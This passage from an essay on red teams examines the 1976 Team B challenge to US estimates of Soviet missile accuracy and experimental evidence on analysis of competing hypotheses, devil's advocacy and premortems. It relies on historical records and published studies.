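The decision is also hard to judge by its result. Friedman and Zeckhauser say that the raid's success does not show the process was sound. Hickok thinks the decision was not "even prudent", although the raid succeeded. Perry, by contrast, credits the success to Obama's meticulous process. But the meetings, the questions and the red team would have been the same if the tall man in the yard had been a drug dealer instead of bin Laden. If the raid had failed, few people would now be praising that process. Admiral Mike Mullen, then the most senior US military officer, believed that Obama would also have lost the 2012 election.

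A record of similar cases could separate the good estimates from the lucky ones. The CIA had at least one recent reason for humility. Less than two years earlier, it had trusted an informant who seemed able to lead it to bin Laden's deputy, but he blew himself up at a base in Khost, Afghanistan, killing seven CIA employees. McRaven's command had raided compounds thousands of times in Iraq and Afghanistan. If analysts had written down the probability that the target was inside before each raid, the White House could have checked how often the target was there when the analysts said 80 or 95 percent.

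## Team B and the accuracy of Soviet missiles, 1976

Obama knew within a day whether bin Laden was in the compound, but judgements about a rival's weapons usually take much longer to check. In 1976 three panels of experts, together called Team B, challenged the views of the CIA and other American intelligence agencies on Soviet nuclear forces. One dispute was over the accuracy of Soviet missiles. More than thirty years later, a researcher published figures from Soviet records. The missiles had been less accurate than the agencies thought before the challenge, and the agencies had afterwards revised their estimate in the wrong direction.

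From about 1974 the Soviet Union deployed intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) that carried several warheads, each aimed at a separate target. The United States kept 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs in hardened underground silos, and a warhead had to land within a few hundred metres of a silo to destroy it. If the Soviet warheads were accurate enough, a surprise attack with a fraction of the Soviet force could destroy most of the Minuteman missiles. By the late 1970s Americans who feared this were warning of a "window of vulnerability".

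### Why the president's advisers wanted a second estimate

The challenge began with the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of prominent outsiders who reviewed the intelligence agencies' work for the president. In August 1975 its chairman, retired admiral George W. Anderson Jr., wrote to President Gerald Ford about the latest National Intelligence Estimate of Soviet strategic forces, the agencies' joint assessment of the threat. He called the estimate "seriously misleading" (Anderson, 1975, *Letter to Mr. President from George W. Anderson Jr. Admiral USN (Ret.)*).

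Anderson complained mostly about overconfidence. The agencies had written that Soviet leaders were extremely unlikely to conclude in the next ten years that they could attack and escape devastating retaliation. He replied that the evidence for this was conflicting, often flimsy and in places non-existent. He picked out three weak points: the accuracy of Soviet missiles, the safety of American missile submarines, and the ability of American bombers to fly in low under Soviet air defences. On accuracy, he said, experts disagreed about what the data meant, and the drafters had simply averaged the best and worst cases. According to the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1975), he told Ford that the United States knew what the Soviet Union would have in two years but not beyond that.

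The board also had reason to suspect that the agencies consistently underestimated Soviet forces. In 1966 they had projected 800 to 1,200 Soviet ICBM launchers by mid-1976. The actual number was 1,601, according to Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*. The estimators of the 1960s had assumed that Soviet leaders would be content with a smaller force than America's, or at most one of similar size. Pulcini's *Breaking the ONE* recounts that policymakers had been complaining about the estimates since about that time. In 1973 William Colby, the director of central intelligence, had abolished the office that wrote them, partly to make more room for dissent.

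Anderson mainly proposed that separate teams analyse the most important questions in competition with the agencies. Colby resisted, and persuaded Ford that it was too late to interfere with the 1975 estimate. Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state and national security adviser, was lukewarm. The State Department's *Intelligence and the Experiment in Competitive Analysis* records him telling Ford that the board was "overdoing the strategic estimate a bit", though he agreed that the estimates could be better. But the board found weaknesses in the 1975 estimate too, and asked again in April 1976. By then George Bush had replaced Colby, and Ford was facing a challenge from hard-liners in his own party who disliked his policy of détente, or relaxing tensions with Moscow. Pulcini thinks Ford gave in because of this pressure.

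### Three panels and twelve ground rules

Leo Cherne, who had succeeded Anderson as chairman, agreed on the procedure with Bush's staff. His *Letter From the Chairman of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board* listed twelve ground rules. Bush had approved a draft with the note "let her fly!!"

The agencies' analysts, whom the letter called the A Team, would write the 1976 estimate in the usual way. Three B Teams, with access to the same information, would write their own assessments of missile accuracy, low-altitude air defence and Soviet strategic objectives. Both sides would finish their drafts at the same time, exchange them and meet. The discussions were meant to make each side defend its use of the evidence in front of people who knew the subject equally well, and Cherne wrote twice that they were not meant to produce a compromise. Afterwards each side could revise its draft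 and comment in writing on the other's. Bush would issue the official estimate as usual, with the B Teams' reports in a separate volume.

Much of this is good practice for a red team. The challengers worked independently from the same evidence, and the disagreements stayed on the record. But neither side had to give probabilities or make predictions that someone could score later, and the members of a panel did not have to disagree with one another. Bush chose the members in consultation with a committee of the advisory board, so the people who had complained about the estimates helped to pick the reviewers.

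This mattered most for the objectives panel, led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia. The CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) lists William Van Cleave, General John Vogt and Seymour Weiss among those at the panel's opening session in August. Pulcini names four members, including Pipes and Daniel Graham, who were already well-known critics of détente and of arms control talks with Moscow. As head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, Graham had pressed the administration to deal with the estimates' faults.

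The sides met formally three times. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), found real give-and-take between the agencies and the two technical panels. The meetings about Soviet objectives went badly. The agencies sent fairly junior specialists to argue with famous and articulate opponents, and neither side changed its position much on the broad issues.

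### Why a few hundred metres mattered

Analysts measure a missile's accuracy by its circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the target within which half the warheads land.

The usual model treats the errors along the line of flight and across it as independent, equally large on average and centred on the target. If each follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the chance that a warhead lands within a distance $r$ of the target is $1 - e^{-r^2/2\sigma^2}$. That chance is one half when $r$ is about $1.18\sigma$, so this distance is the CEP. Now suppose that a warhead destroys a silo if it lands within a certain lethal radius, and otherwise does nothing. Rewriting the expression in terms of the CEP gives the textbook formula:

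$$P(\text{kill}) = 1 - 0.5^{(\text{lethal radius}/\text{CEP})^2}$$

With an assumed lethal radius of 400 metres, a warhead with a CEP of 400 metres has a 50 percent chance of destroying a silo. The chance rises to about 76 percent with a CEP of 280 metres and falls to 23 percent with a CEP of 650 metres. If an attacker aimed two warheads at each of the 1,000 Minuteman silos, and every warhead worked and their errors were independent, about 60 silos would survive at 280 metres, 250 at 400 metres and 590 at 650 metres.

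Accuracy also matters more than yield, because a warhead's lethal radius grows only with the cube root of its yield. Halving the CEP helps the attacker as much as multiplying the yield by eight. Anderson told Ford that the gap between the official accuracy figure and the accuracy he thought possible was equivalent to an almost tenfold increase in explosive effect on the target. If he meant yield, and started from the agencies' figure of about 470 metres, he had in mind a CEP of roughly 220 metres.

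### The estimates and the Soviet records

In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, Podvig (2008) compared the American estimates with the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defence industry to the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee. The last column below is calculated with the formula, again using a lethal radius of 400 metres.

| Missiles | Source of the figure | CEP | Chance that one warhead destroys a silo |
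|---|---|---|---|
| First multiple-warhead missiles | US estimate, 1974 | about 470 m | 39 percent |
| First multiple-warhead missiles | US estimates after 1976 | about 400 m | 50 percent |
| First multiple-warhead missiles | Soviet records | 650–700 m | 20–23 percent |
| Next generation | US estimates, late 1970s | 220–280 m | 76–90 percent |
| Next generation | Soviet records | 350–430 m | 45–60 percent |

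The 1974 figure already overstated Soviet accuracy by about 200 metres, and the revision made the error larger. The agencies may have been more careful in 1974 than the table suggests. Podvig describes their consensus as being that the accuracy was *no better* than about 470 metres, which was true. If they meant this literally, the revision replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one.

Soviet engineers recorded a missile's "maximum error", which Podvig divided by 2.3 to get a CEP. This fits the standard model, in which their maximum error of 2.7 standard deviations is about 2.3 times the CEP. The conversion would have to be badly wrong for the American figures to be right. Getting a CEP of 400 metres from the records for the first missiles would mean dividing by at least 3.7. For one of the later missiles, Podvig also had the miss distances of individual warheads in flight tests, which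 gave a CEP of about 400 metres. Those tests covered about 6,300 kilometres, while a real attack would have covered 8,000 to 9,000. Errors normally grow with distance, so the missiles would probably have been less accurate in a war.

Podvig then estimated how many Minuteman silos the real Soviet force could have destroyed with two warheads aimed at each. In 1981 the agencies had put the expected damage at 75 to 80 percent of the silos, rising to about 90 percent by the middle of the decade. Podvig calculated that the Soviet force barely reached the 75 to 80 percent level in 1991. His model was simpler than the agencies', but it gave much the same results when he used their figures for accuracy and yield, so the disagreement comes from the inputs rather than the method.

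Anderson was right that the data allowed no "confident, precise" figure for the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and an error of 200 metres supports this. But he drew attention to only one of the two directions in which the figure could be wrong. On the reading above, his alternative of about 220 metres was much further from the truth than the figure he was attacking. When evidence is thin, a good argument for more uncertainty supports widening the range in both directions.

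### What the challenge changed

Team B's direct effect on the accuracy estimates was probably small. At most, the panel was responsible for the change from 470 to 400 metres. Podvig writes that the agencies at first contested the panel's conclusions but generally assumed the better accuracy in estimates issued after 1976. He does not think this revision by itself significantly changed the assessed threat. Garthoff doubts that the panel was responsible for even that much. He writes that where later estimates moved towards Team B's views on particular weapons, they did so because of new evidence.

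The larger error came from flight tests. In October 1977 the Soviet Union began testing improved versions of its missiles. Podvig thinks the agencies mistook these for the new generation, which they had not expected until the early or middle 1980s, and so credited them with a CEP of 220 to 280 metres. Since about 1974 the agencies had estimated that the next generation might achieve 280 metres, so on accuracy they mainly brought forward their own forecast, which predated Team B. Garthoff adds that the tests of late 1977 and early 1978 seemed to give better results than analysts expected. In 1974 the agencies had said the Minutemen would become vulnerable between 1981 and 1985. By 1978 they thought this would happen by 1980 or 1981.

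In the table, the revision that followed Team B raises the chance of destroying a silo by 11 percentage points, and the figures assigned to the new missiles raise it by a further 26 to 40 points. Team B's challenge may have made analysts readier to believe the figures for the new missiles, but that is hard to show. Garthoff reports that the agencies overestimated the pace of Soviet modernisation in every annual estimate from 1974 to 1986. These overestimates began two years before Team B met, so its panels cannot have started them.

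Garthoff also writes that the agencies *under*estimated Soviet accuracy in the early 1970s, which does not fit Podvig's figures for the missiles deployed from 1974. Podvig's evidence is better on this point, because Garthoff relied heavily on a 1989 CIA review, written before Soviet records of this kind were open to researchers.

In 1985, according to Podvig, the agencies corrected their estimate of the CEP of the SS-19, one of the newer missiles, from about 220 metres to about 390, well within the range in the Soviet records. At about the same time they postponed their projected date of Minuteman vulnerability to the early 1990s, which agrees with Podvig's calculation. By then the fear of a window of vulnerability had helped persuade the United States to build new land-based missiles that could attack Soviet silos. Even the alarming estimates never implied that the Soviet Union could attack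 safely, because American submarines and bombers would have survived. In 1980 the agencies judged that those two forces could destroy more than 70 percent of the Soviet economy's value without the Minutemen.

### The Senate review

The Senate committee's report came out in February 1978, when none of the Soviet figures were available. The committee approved of outside review and thought the two technical panels had clearly been constructive. It mostly criticized the objectives panel, writing that because the members came from one segment of opinion, "the outcome of the exercise was predetermined". The panel had also spent much of its effort attacking far older estimates, although the advisory board and the director of central intelligence had agreed that it would write an alternative to parts of the 1976 one. Details then leaked to the press in what the committee called a garbled and one-sided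 form. The New York Times reported that Team B had turned the official estimate around by 180 degrees, but the committee said this was false.

Decades before Congress legally required alternative analysis, the committee recommended that outside critiques continue, with broadly representative panels and closer supervision. It also wanted analysts to state the assumptions behind their estimates and identify what had changed since the previous year. But it did not try to judge whose estimates were correct, and it praised the technical panels only for how they had worked. On missile accuracy, qualified people had argued constructively over the same evidence, but the official estimate that followed was worse than the previous one.

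Malcolm Wallop, a Republican member, objected to this omission in separate views printed with the report. He wrote that an estimate's quality depends above all on its accuracy, so it is "logically impossible" to judge opposing arguments without asking which is true. He was right, though no senator could have established the answer in 1978. Wallop thought it was already clear. He said the agencies' predictions had kept turning out wrong for ten years. They had predicted that the Soviet Union would not build as many missiles as the United States, then that it would not build many more, and then that it would not seek the ability to fight and win a nuclear war.

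The first part of this record is accurate, as the figures for ICBM launchers show, but the record was a much weaker guide to the next error than Wallop supposed. In December 1957 the same agencies had predicted up to 500 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961, when there turned out to be four. In the early 1970s they expected multiple-warhead missiles sooner than the Soviet Union deployed them, and from 1970 to 1977 they tended to overestimate the number of warheads. A base rate drawn from the whole record would have included errors in both directions. The underestimates that the critics remembered also concerned how many missiles Soviet leaders would choose to build, so they were weak evidence of how well Soviet engineers could guide them.

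Gary Hart, a Democrat, thought the exercise was "little more than a camouflage" for a political effort to make the estimates bleaker. He said the board had called the estimates deficient because it disagreed with their conclusions. He pointed out that the agencies already had a procedure for dissent, which the armed services often used, and that the Defense Department had more people on the A Team than either the CIA or the State Department. He saw value in worst-case analysis, but he wanted the main estimate to give the director's best judgement of what was likely. Hart's account of the motives is hard to prove. It fits the objectives panel better than the two technical panels, which cooperated with the agencies.

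### A panel chosen for its conclusions

In the Team B report, *Intelligence Community Experiment in Competitive Analysis* (1976), the objectives panel wrote that its task was to determine whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious, and so more threatening, than the agencies believed. Excerpts appear in the National Institute for Public Policy's *Intelligence Report of Team B* (2025), a sympathetic account. The panel's members already believed that Soviet aims were more ambitious, so they were almost certain to find that a good case could be made. Their verdict should therefore have changed a reader's mind very little, for the same reason that Obama should have discounted the percentages of anyone ordered to argue that bin Laden was absent. This is true even if the members were sincere, because whoever picked them could have known roughly what they would say.

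The Democratic senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan gave the best defence of the selection. He wrote that the review was meant to find out why earlier estimates had been so misleading, so it made sense to choose people who had disagreed with them. By the same reasoning, a 1962 review of the "missile gap", the false belief that the Soviet Union was far ahead in ICBMs, should have used people who had doubted it. Choosing critics is reasonable when the direction of the error is already known, as it was in 1962, because satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet missiles were not there. In 1976 there was comparable evidence about past launcher numbers, but none about missile accuracy or Soviet intentions. Moynihan also rightly proposed judging each line of argument by how well it had predicted and explained recent events.

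The objectives panel did badly by that test. Garthoff, who had opposed the panel's view of Soviet aims at the time, concludes that virtually all its criticisms of the 1976 estimate proved wrong. The panel expected 500 Soviet Backfire bombers by 1984, but there were 235. It also expected a mobile anti-missile system, which never appeared. It described a military build-up with no sign of economic restraint, although Soviet leaders had just slowed the growth of military spending.

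One of the panel's arguments was faulty whatever the facts turned out to be. The agencies had found no sign that the Soviet Union was developing ways to detect submarines without using sound. The panel treated this lack of evidence as ominous, but it should have lowered the estimated probability of such a program, if only slightly.

The panel's best argument was that the agencies were mirror-imaging. American officials thought of nuclear war as mutual suicide, and the panel said the agencies had wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders did too. Wallop agreed, and cited Soviet military writings in which nuclear wars have winners and losers. The challenge was fair, because a similar assumption had helped produce the low projections of the 1960s. The National Institute for Public Policy credits the panel with changing how the CIA evaluated the Soviet threat. *Team B: The Reality Behind the Myth*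 (Pipes, 1986) presents the episode as part of a wider change in American strategic thinking, after which a senior official could say that anyone in his job who did not prepare to prevail in a war deserved impeachment. These claims are about the panel's influence, which it could have had even if its judgements about the Soviet Union were wrong.

Podvig's documents suggest that Team B was wrong about Soviet aims. The Soviet programme of the 1970s focused mainly on missiles that could survive an attack and be fired afterwards. Engineers tested a guided warhead that would have been much more accurate, but the government shelved it in 1980, an odd choice for leaders preparing to destroy American silos. This evidence is less decisive than the accuracy figures, because a country that hoped to win a nuclear war would also want its missiles to survive an attack. The panel also made its claims hard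 to test. It wrote that it would concentrate on what Soviet leaders were striving for, without trying to assess their chances of success, and that within ten years they "may well expect" to achieve a degree of military superiority.

Anderson's 1975 letter had suggested a fairer design, in which the agencies would make their best case that the country faced a serious problem and also their best case that it did not. In the experiment, the objectives panel was asked to make only the first case. The Senate committee's remedy, a representative panel, would have included the other side, but it might not have improved the estimate of missile accuracy. A panel whose members' estimates ranged from the board's possible 220 metres to the agencies' 470 would have looked balanced in Washington, but every estimate would have been below the 650 to 700 metres in the Soviet records.

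## Experiments on devil's advocates, premortems and competing hypotheses

In an experiment, researchers can randomly assign some people to use a challenge technique and compare them with others who work as they normally would. The 1976 Team B exercise allows no such comparison, because nobody can know what the intelligence agencies would have estimated on their own. Only a few experiments have measured whether a technique made people's judgements more accurate. More often, researchers have counted the reasons or solutions people came up with, or asked how confident they felt.

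One of the few tests of accuracy examined Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed to stop analysts from settling too early on a favourite explanation. The US government's handbook calls ACH "highly effective" for problems with a lot of data, but cites no evidence for this, as Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) point out in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*. They tested ACH on British intelligence analysts and found no gain in accuracy.

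### How Analysis of Competing Hypotheses works

An analyst lists all the possible explanations across the top of a table and all the significant evidence down the side. She rates how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation, from −2 for "highly inconsistent" to 2 for "highly consistent", and removes any evidence that fits every explanation equally well, since it can't help her choose. She then adds up the negative ratings in each column and treats the explanation with the least inconsistency as the most likely. Before reporting her conclusions, she checks whether they would change if she had misread a few crucial items. She also lists future events that would help her choose between the explanations.

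The weak point is the addition, because the positive ratings don't count. Mandel and colleagues give the example of explanation A, with ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and explanation B, with ratings of 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. ACH ranks B above A, because B has one point of inconsistency and A has two. Yet four of the five pieces of evidence fit A better. Suppose each of those four is twice as likely to turn up if A is true as if B is true, and the fifth is half as likely. If A and B seemed equally likely at first, and the five pieces are independent, Bayes' rule gives odds in favour of A of

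$$2 \times 2 \times 2 \times 2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 8 \text{ to } 1$$

Mandel and colleagues suspect that the rule comes from misapplying the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that evidence can refute a universal claim but never prove it. One black swan refutes "all swans are white". But a claim such as "Iran is developing a nuclear weapon" concerns a single case, and almost no single piece of evidence could refute it outright, so an analyst has to weigh the evidence for it as well as against it. ACH also has no step for considering base rates.

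### The trial with British analysts

The fifty analysts had signed up for an intelligence training course. On average, they were 28 years old and had about 14 months' experience. Mandel and colleagues randomly assigned half of them to take the ACH training and then use the technique on a test problem. The other half did the problem before the training and could reason however they liked.

The problem concerned a person detained in an imaginary region with four tribes. The Acanda made up 5 percent of the population, the Bango 20 percent, the Conda 30 percent and the Dengo 45 percent. The analysts learned twelve facts about the detainee and how common each characteristic was in each tribe. For example, the detainee was under 40, as were 90 percent of the Conda and Dengo but 10 percent of the Acanda and Bango. The analysts then gave the probability that the detainee belonged to each tribe.

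All the relevant figures were on the page, so the researchers could calculate the correct probabilities with Bayes' rule, treating the twelve characteristics as independent within each tribe. The correct probabilities were 8 percent for the Acanda, 15 for the Bango, 46 for the Conda and 31 for the Dengo. The researchers scored each analyst by the average gap between the analyst's four probabilities and the correct ones.

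| Average result | Without ACH | With ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Gap from the correct probabilities | 21 points | 26 points |
| Sum of the four probabilities | 154 percent | 177 percent |
| Correlation with the correct ranking of the tribes | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Correlation between an analyst's ratings of how useful each fact was and its real usefulness | 0.17 | 0.68 |

Only the difference in the last row was statistically significant. ACH made the analysts much better at noticing which facts were informative, probably because it made them compare each fact with all four tribes, but it didn't make their probabilities more accurate. Analysts who judged the facts' usefulness well also tended to give more accurate probabilities if they had not used ACH, but there was almost no such link among those who had. Mandel and colleagues suggest that ACH helped people examine the evidence and then gave them a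 poor rule for combining it, though they call this explanation speculative.

The gap in accuracy is weak evidence that ACH does harm, because a difference of that size could easily arise by chance with 25 people in each group. The trial is better evidence against a large benefit, since the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference ran from 2 points in favour of ACH to 11 points against it.

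Mandel and colleagues expected critics to object that real intelligence problems don't come with precise percentages and a complete list of explanations. They see no compelling reason why a technique that fails on an easy problem should succeed on a harder one. This is a good reply about weighing evidence, but it is less convincing about the first step of ACH, listing every possible explanation. That step could help an analyst who would otherwise have considered only one, but the test didn't measure this because it supplied all four explanations from the start. The analysts also worked alone, whereas agencies often use these techniques in groups.

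Earlier experiments had mixed results. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a 2016 RAND review by Artner, Girven and Bruce, describes two controlled experiments with American military analysts, published in 2000. Structured hypothesis testing made the analysts markedly more accurate in one experiment and had little effect in the other. In a 2004 experiment by the MITRE Corporation, analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, but only among people with no professional background in intelligence.

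*Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, a dissertation that reviews a large sample of studies, is more favourable and rates the evidence for ACH as moderate to strong. It also concludes that weighing the evidence seems to matter more than looking for evidence against a hypothesis, which undermines the way ACH adds up its ratings. A 2017 review by Stephen Coulthart endorses ACH in similar terms, but Mandel and colleagues reject that endorsement because they say the existing studies were small or poorly controlled, and almost none measured accuracy.

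### The unpacking effect

The detainee belonged to exactly one tribe, so the analysts' four probabilities should have added up to 100 percent, but they added up to more than 150 percent in both groups. But when the researchers asked how likely the detainee was to be friendly (Bango or Dengo) or hostile (Acanda or Conda), the analysts' two probabilities added up to 98 percent without ACH and 95 percent with it.

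When an event is split into more specific possibilities, people give those possibilities a higher total probability than they give the event as a whole. Psychologists call this the unpacking effect. One explanation is that people judge how likely something is by how much support for it comes to mind, and each possibility brings up its own support. In two experiments that Mandel published in 2005, students' estimates of the chance of terrorism by al-Qaeda and of terrorism by anyone else added up, on average, to 2.4 times the estimate for terrorism in general.

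Red teams spend much of their time describing ways something could happen, which can make it seem more likely. Suppose a team describes four separate routes by which a rival could field a weapon before 2030, and an official gives each a 10 percent chance of being the one that succeeds. The total is 40 percent, but the same official might have said 15 percent if asked only whether the rival would field the weapon by then. Officials can catch this by estimating both the chance of each route and the overall chance, then reconciling the two. They can also assign a probability to "none of these" and make the whole list add up to 100 percent.

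The unpacking effect may also explain why imagining detailed futures can make forecasts worse. Artner and colleagues note that in a 2005 book the psychologist Philip Tetlock described two experiments in which developing scenarios made experts' predictions less accurate. If people judge each vivid scenario to be fairly likely, the probabilities they assign can easily add up to more than 100 percent, with too much given to outcomes that will never happen.

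Heuer and his co-author Randolph Pherson replied that intelligence agencies use scenarios to show policymakers several futures they might face, not to make predictions. That is a reasonable use, but a minister who reads four scenarios still has to decide how much money to spend on each, which depends on how likely each one seems. The reply would be stronger if agencies had separate forecasters estimate those likelihoods.

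### Correcting probabilities afterwards

Mandel and colleagues also tried to improve the analysts' answers without retraining anyone. They first made each analyst's four probabilities coherent by changing them as little as possible so that they added up to 100 percent. For example, if an analyst gave 20, 30, 40 and 30 percent, which total 120, the corrected probabilities are 15, 25, 35 and 25. This correction reduced the average error from 23 points to 15. It also removed nearly all the difference in accuracy between the analysts who used ACH and those who did not, so the technique's apparent harm came mostly from totals that were too high.

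The researchers then averaged the corrected answers of all fifty analysts, which cut the error to 9 points, 61 percent below the original 23. Most of the gain from averaging came with the first three analysts, so a small office could get much of the benefit.

The 61 percent overstates how much the analysts collectively knew. When Mandel and colleagues applied the same procedure to randomly generated answers, the error fell by about as much. Random answers that add up to 100 percent average out at 25 percent for each tribe, which is only about 13 points from the correct probabilities. Someone who ignored all twelve facts and repeated the tribes' shares of the population would have had an error of just under 10 points. That is almost as good as the averaged answers of fifty trained analysts, and far better than a typical analyst working alone.

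The analysts did have some knowledge, though, which averaging brought out. As the researchers averaged more analysts' answers, the result got steadily better at ranking the tribes from most to least likely, while averaging random answers gave no such improvement. Still, the population shares alone would have correlated at 0.8 with the correct ranking, against about 0.25 for the individual analysts. Reminding these analysts to start from the base rates might have helped more than ACH.

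### Assigned and sincere dissent

Experiments on devil's advocacy at first seem to contradict one another. In 1990 the management researcher Charles Schwenk published a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier experiments. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), it found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than those who were not. *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, by Valacich and Schwenk, likewise says that in past research devil's advocacy worked better than relying on experts without any conflict.

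The same was true of dialectical inquiry, in which the critic must also propose an alternative. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared dialectical inquiry with devil's advocacy in 25 groups working on a complicated planning task. The devil's advocacy groups produced better assumptions but took longer to plan.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth studied whether a devil's advocate works as well as a person who really disagrees. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) gives a first-hand account of two experiments. In the first, people sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive. All of them favoured a low sum. The messages they read were scripted. In some groups, one supposed member argued for a much higher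 sum, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were the same in both cases.

Afterwards the participants wrote down their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate wrote more thoughts in support of their own original view.

In the second experiment, reported in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers measured the number and quality of people's solutions to a management problem. They compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion nobody knew, one known to believe the opposite, and one known to believe what she was arguing. The script was again the same each time. Only the sincere dissenter led people to find more solutions, and more creative ones.

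It is surprising that the advocate who believed her own argument failed. People knew she held the view, so her assignment gave them no reason to discount it, as they might discount the objections of a sceptic ordered to object whatever the evidence. Yet the assignment still seems to have changed how they engaged with her. Nemeth suggests this is because nobody can hope to change the mind of a person who is playing a part.

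Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, found a similar advantage for sincere dissent among 201 employees and managers working in groups of three. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already favour, and real disagreement among members did more to prevent this than devil's advocacy did.

These results are compatible with Schwenk's, because a devil's advocate may be better than no challenge and still be worse than a colleague who really disagrees. However, the evidence that devil's advocates improve judgements comes from Schwenk's comparison, not from the experiments on sincerity, in which Nemeth measured thoughts and solutions and Schulz-Hardt and colleagues measured the search for information. More balanced thinking could well lead to better forecasts, but neither group tested this. Team B's members appear to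 have disagreed with the agencies sincerely, but the agencies' estimate of missile accuracy moved in the wrong direction afterwards.

Researchers have also begun to give the role to AI systems. In one experimental design, a language model follows a group's discussion and puts forward an opposing view after every four turns. The researchers want to make it easier for junior members of a hierarchical group to disagree, so they study how safe and fair the discussion feels rather than how accurate forecasts are. An AI system that objects on a schedule is an assigned advocate, and people may discount it as they discounted Nemeth's. Asking the system for its own probability, without telling it to disagree, would be closer to a second opinion. AI systems could also make it easier to test challenges on many judgements, because a language model can produce several hundred objections at little cost.

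### Premortems

Research from 1989 by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people gave about 30 percent more reasons for an event when they imagined it had already happened. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007), the article that made premortems popular, misquoted this as a 30 percent improvement in correctly identifying the reasons. The misquotation became the best-known figure about premortems. Collins points out the error in *The premortem*. The researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good, and a group can easily lengthen its list by adding implausible ones.

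Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, asked 178 university students to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, under five conditions. According to Collins, a premortem reduced the students' confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or only cons. Once the students had suggested solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, also found, in an experiment with 53 students, that a premortem lowered confidence in a plan for dealing with a computer security breach. In a second experiment, with 43 students, it made no difference whether people did the premortem alone or in a group.

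Lowering confidence improves forecasts only if people were overconfident. Suppose an analyst gives each event in a set an 80 percent chance, and a premortem lowers this to 70 percent. If such events happen 60 percent of the time, the analyst's expected Brier score improves from 0.28 to 0.25. If they happen 90 percent of the time, it worsens from 0.10 to 0.13. The second case is plausible in intelligence work, because Mandel and Alan Barnes found in 2014 that analysts' strategic forecasts were underconfident.

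*Restructuring Structured Analytic Techniques in Intelligence* (2018), by Welton Chang, Elissabeth Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock, extends this criticism to structured analytic techniques in general. Agencies teach the techniques to correct errors in one direction, such as overconfidence, without checking which way their analysts err. Correcting for overconfidence can then make analysts underconfident.

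Their other main criticism is that agencies neglect noise, the random variation between different analysts' judgements of the same evidence. A technique with many loosely defined steps can add to it. ACH, for example, has no exact definition of "consistent" and no rule for how strong a conflict must be to score −2. Mandel and colleagues imagine three analysts who agree that five pieces of evidence conflict slightly with explanation A and three conflict more seriously with B. All of them score each slight conflict −1, so A totals −5. One analyst uses −2 readily, gives B a total of −6 and prefers A. Another rarely uses it, gives B −3 and prefers B. The third uses it twice, so the two explanations tie.

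A premortem could also help people avoid failure by leading them to change the plan, even if it doesn't improve their forecasts. The evidence on this is mixed. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports three studies and a pilot with 2,345 people, who predicted basketball and fantasy football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems lowered their confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But people who did one were more likely to blame their imagined failure on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, and no more likely to do anything to improve their results. Blaming outside causes is a particular problem for the British version, which is supposed to trace each failure to a decision the planners control.

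Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams with 68 members in total during year-long projects to make computer games. On average, each team thought of 17.8 reasons why its project might fail and 16.7 ways to prevent failure. One common worry was that the game was too complicated, but few teams simplified their designs.

The most encouraging experiment, described by Collins, was published by Gallop and Bischoff in 2016. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to small teams and gave each team 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. Some teams used a premortem and others ordinary brainstorming. An expert panel scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and suggested more effective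 changes to the plan. They were also better at finding the unexpected problems that had arisen in the real project the exercise was based on.

That last measure comes closer to measuring accuracy than a count of reasons or a rating of confidence does, because the panel could compare the teams' answers with what had actually gone wrong. But it tests only whether people can name a risk, not whether they can judge how likely it is. Someone who lists fifty dangers is more likely to include the real one than someone who lists ten, but a manager with the money to deal with only five needs to know which to choose.

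### RAND's review and the case for transparency

Artner and colleagues read finished intelligence reports to see what the techniques had contributed. Their sample was 29 CIA assessments and 14 National Intelligence Council products from July 2014, and 20 CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency documents from 2013. Of these 63 documents, 18 showed some use of a structured technique. Many analysts told the reviewers that the techniques took too long, so the low figure is not surprising. *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs* reports a survey of 80 analysts at one agency, in which one in three never used the techniques.

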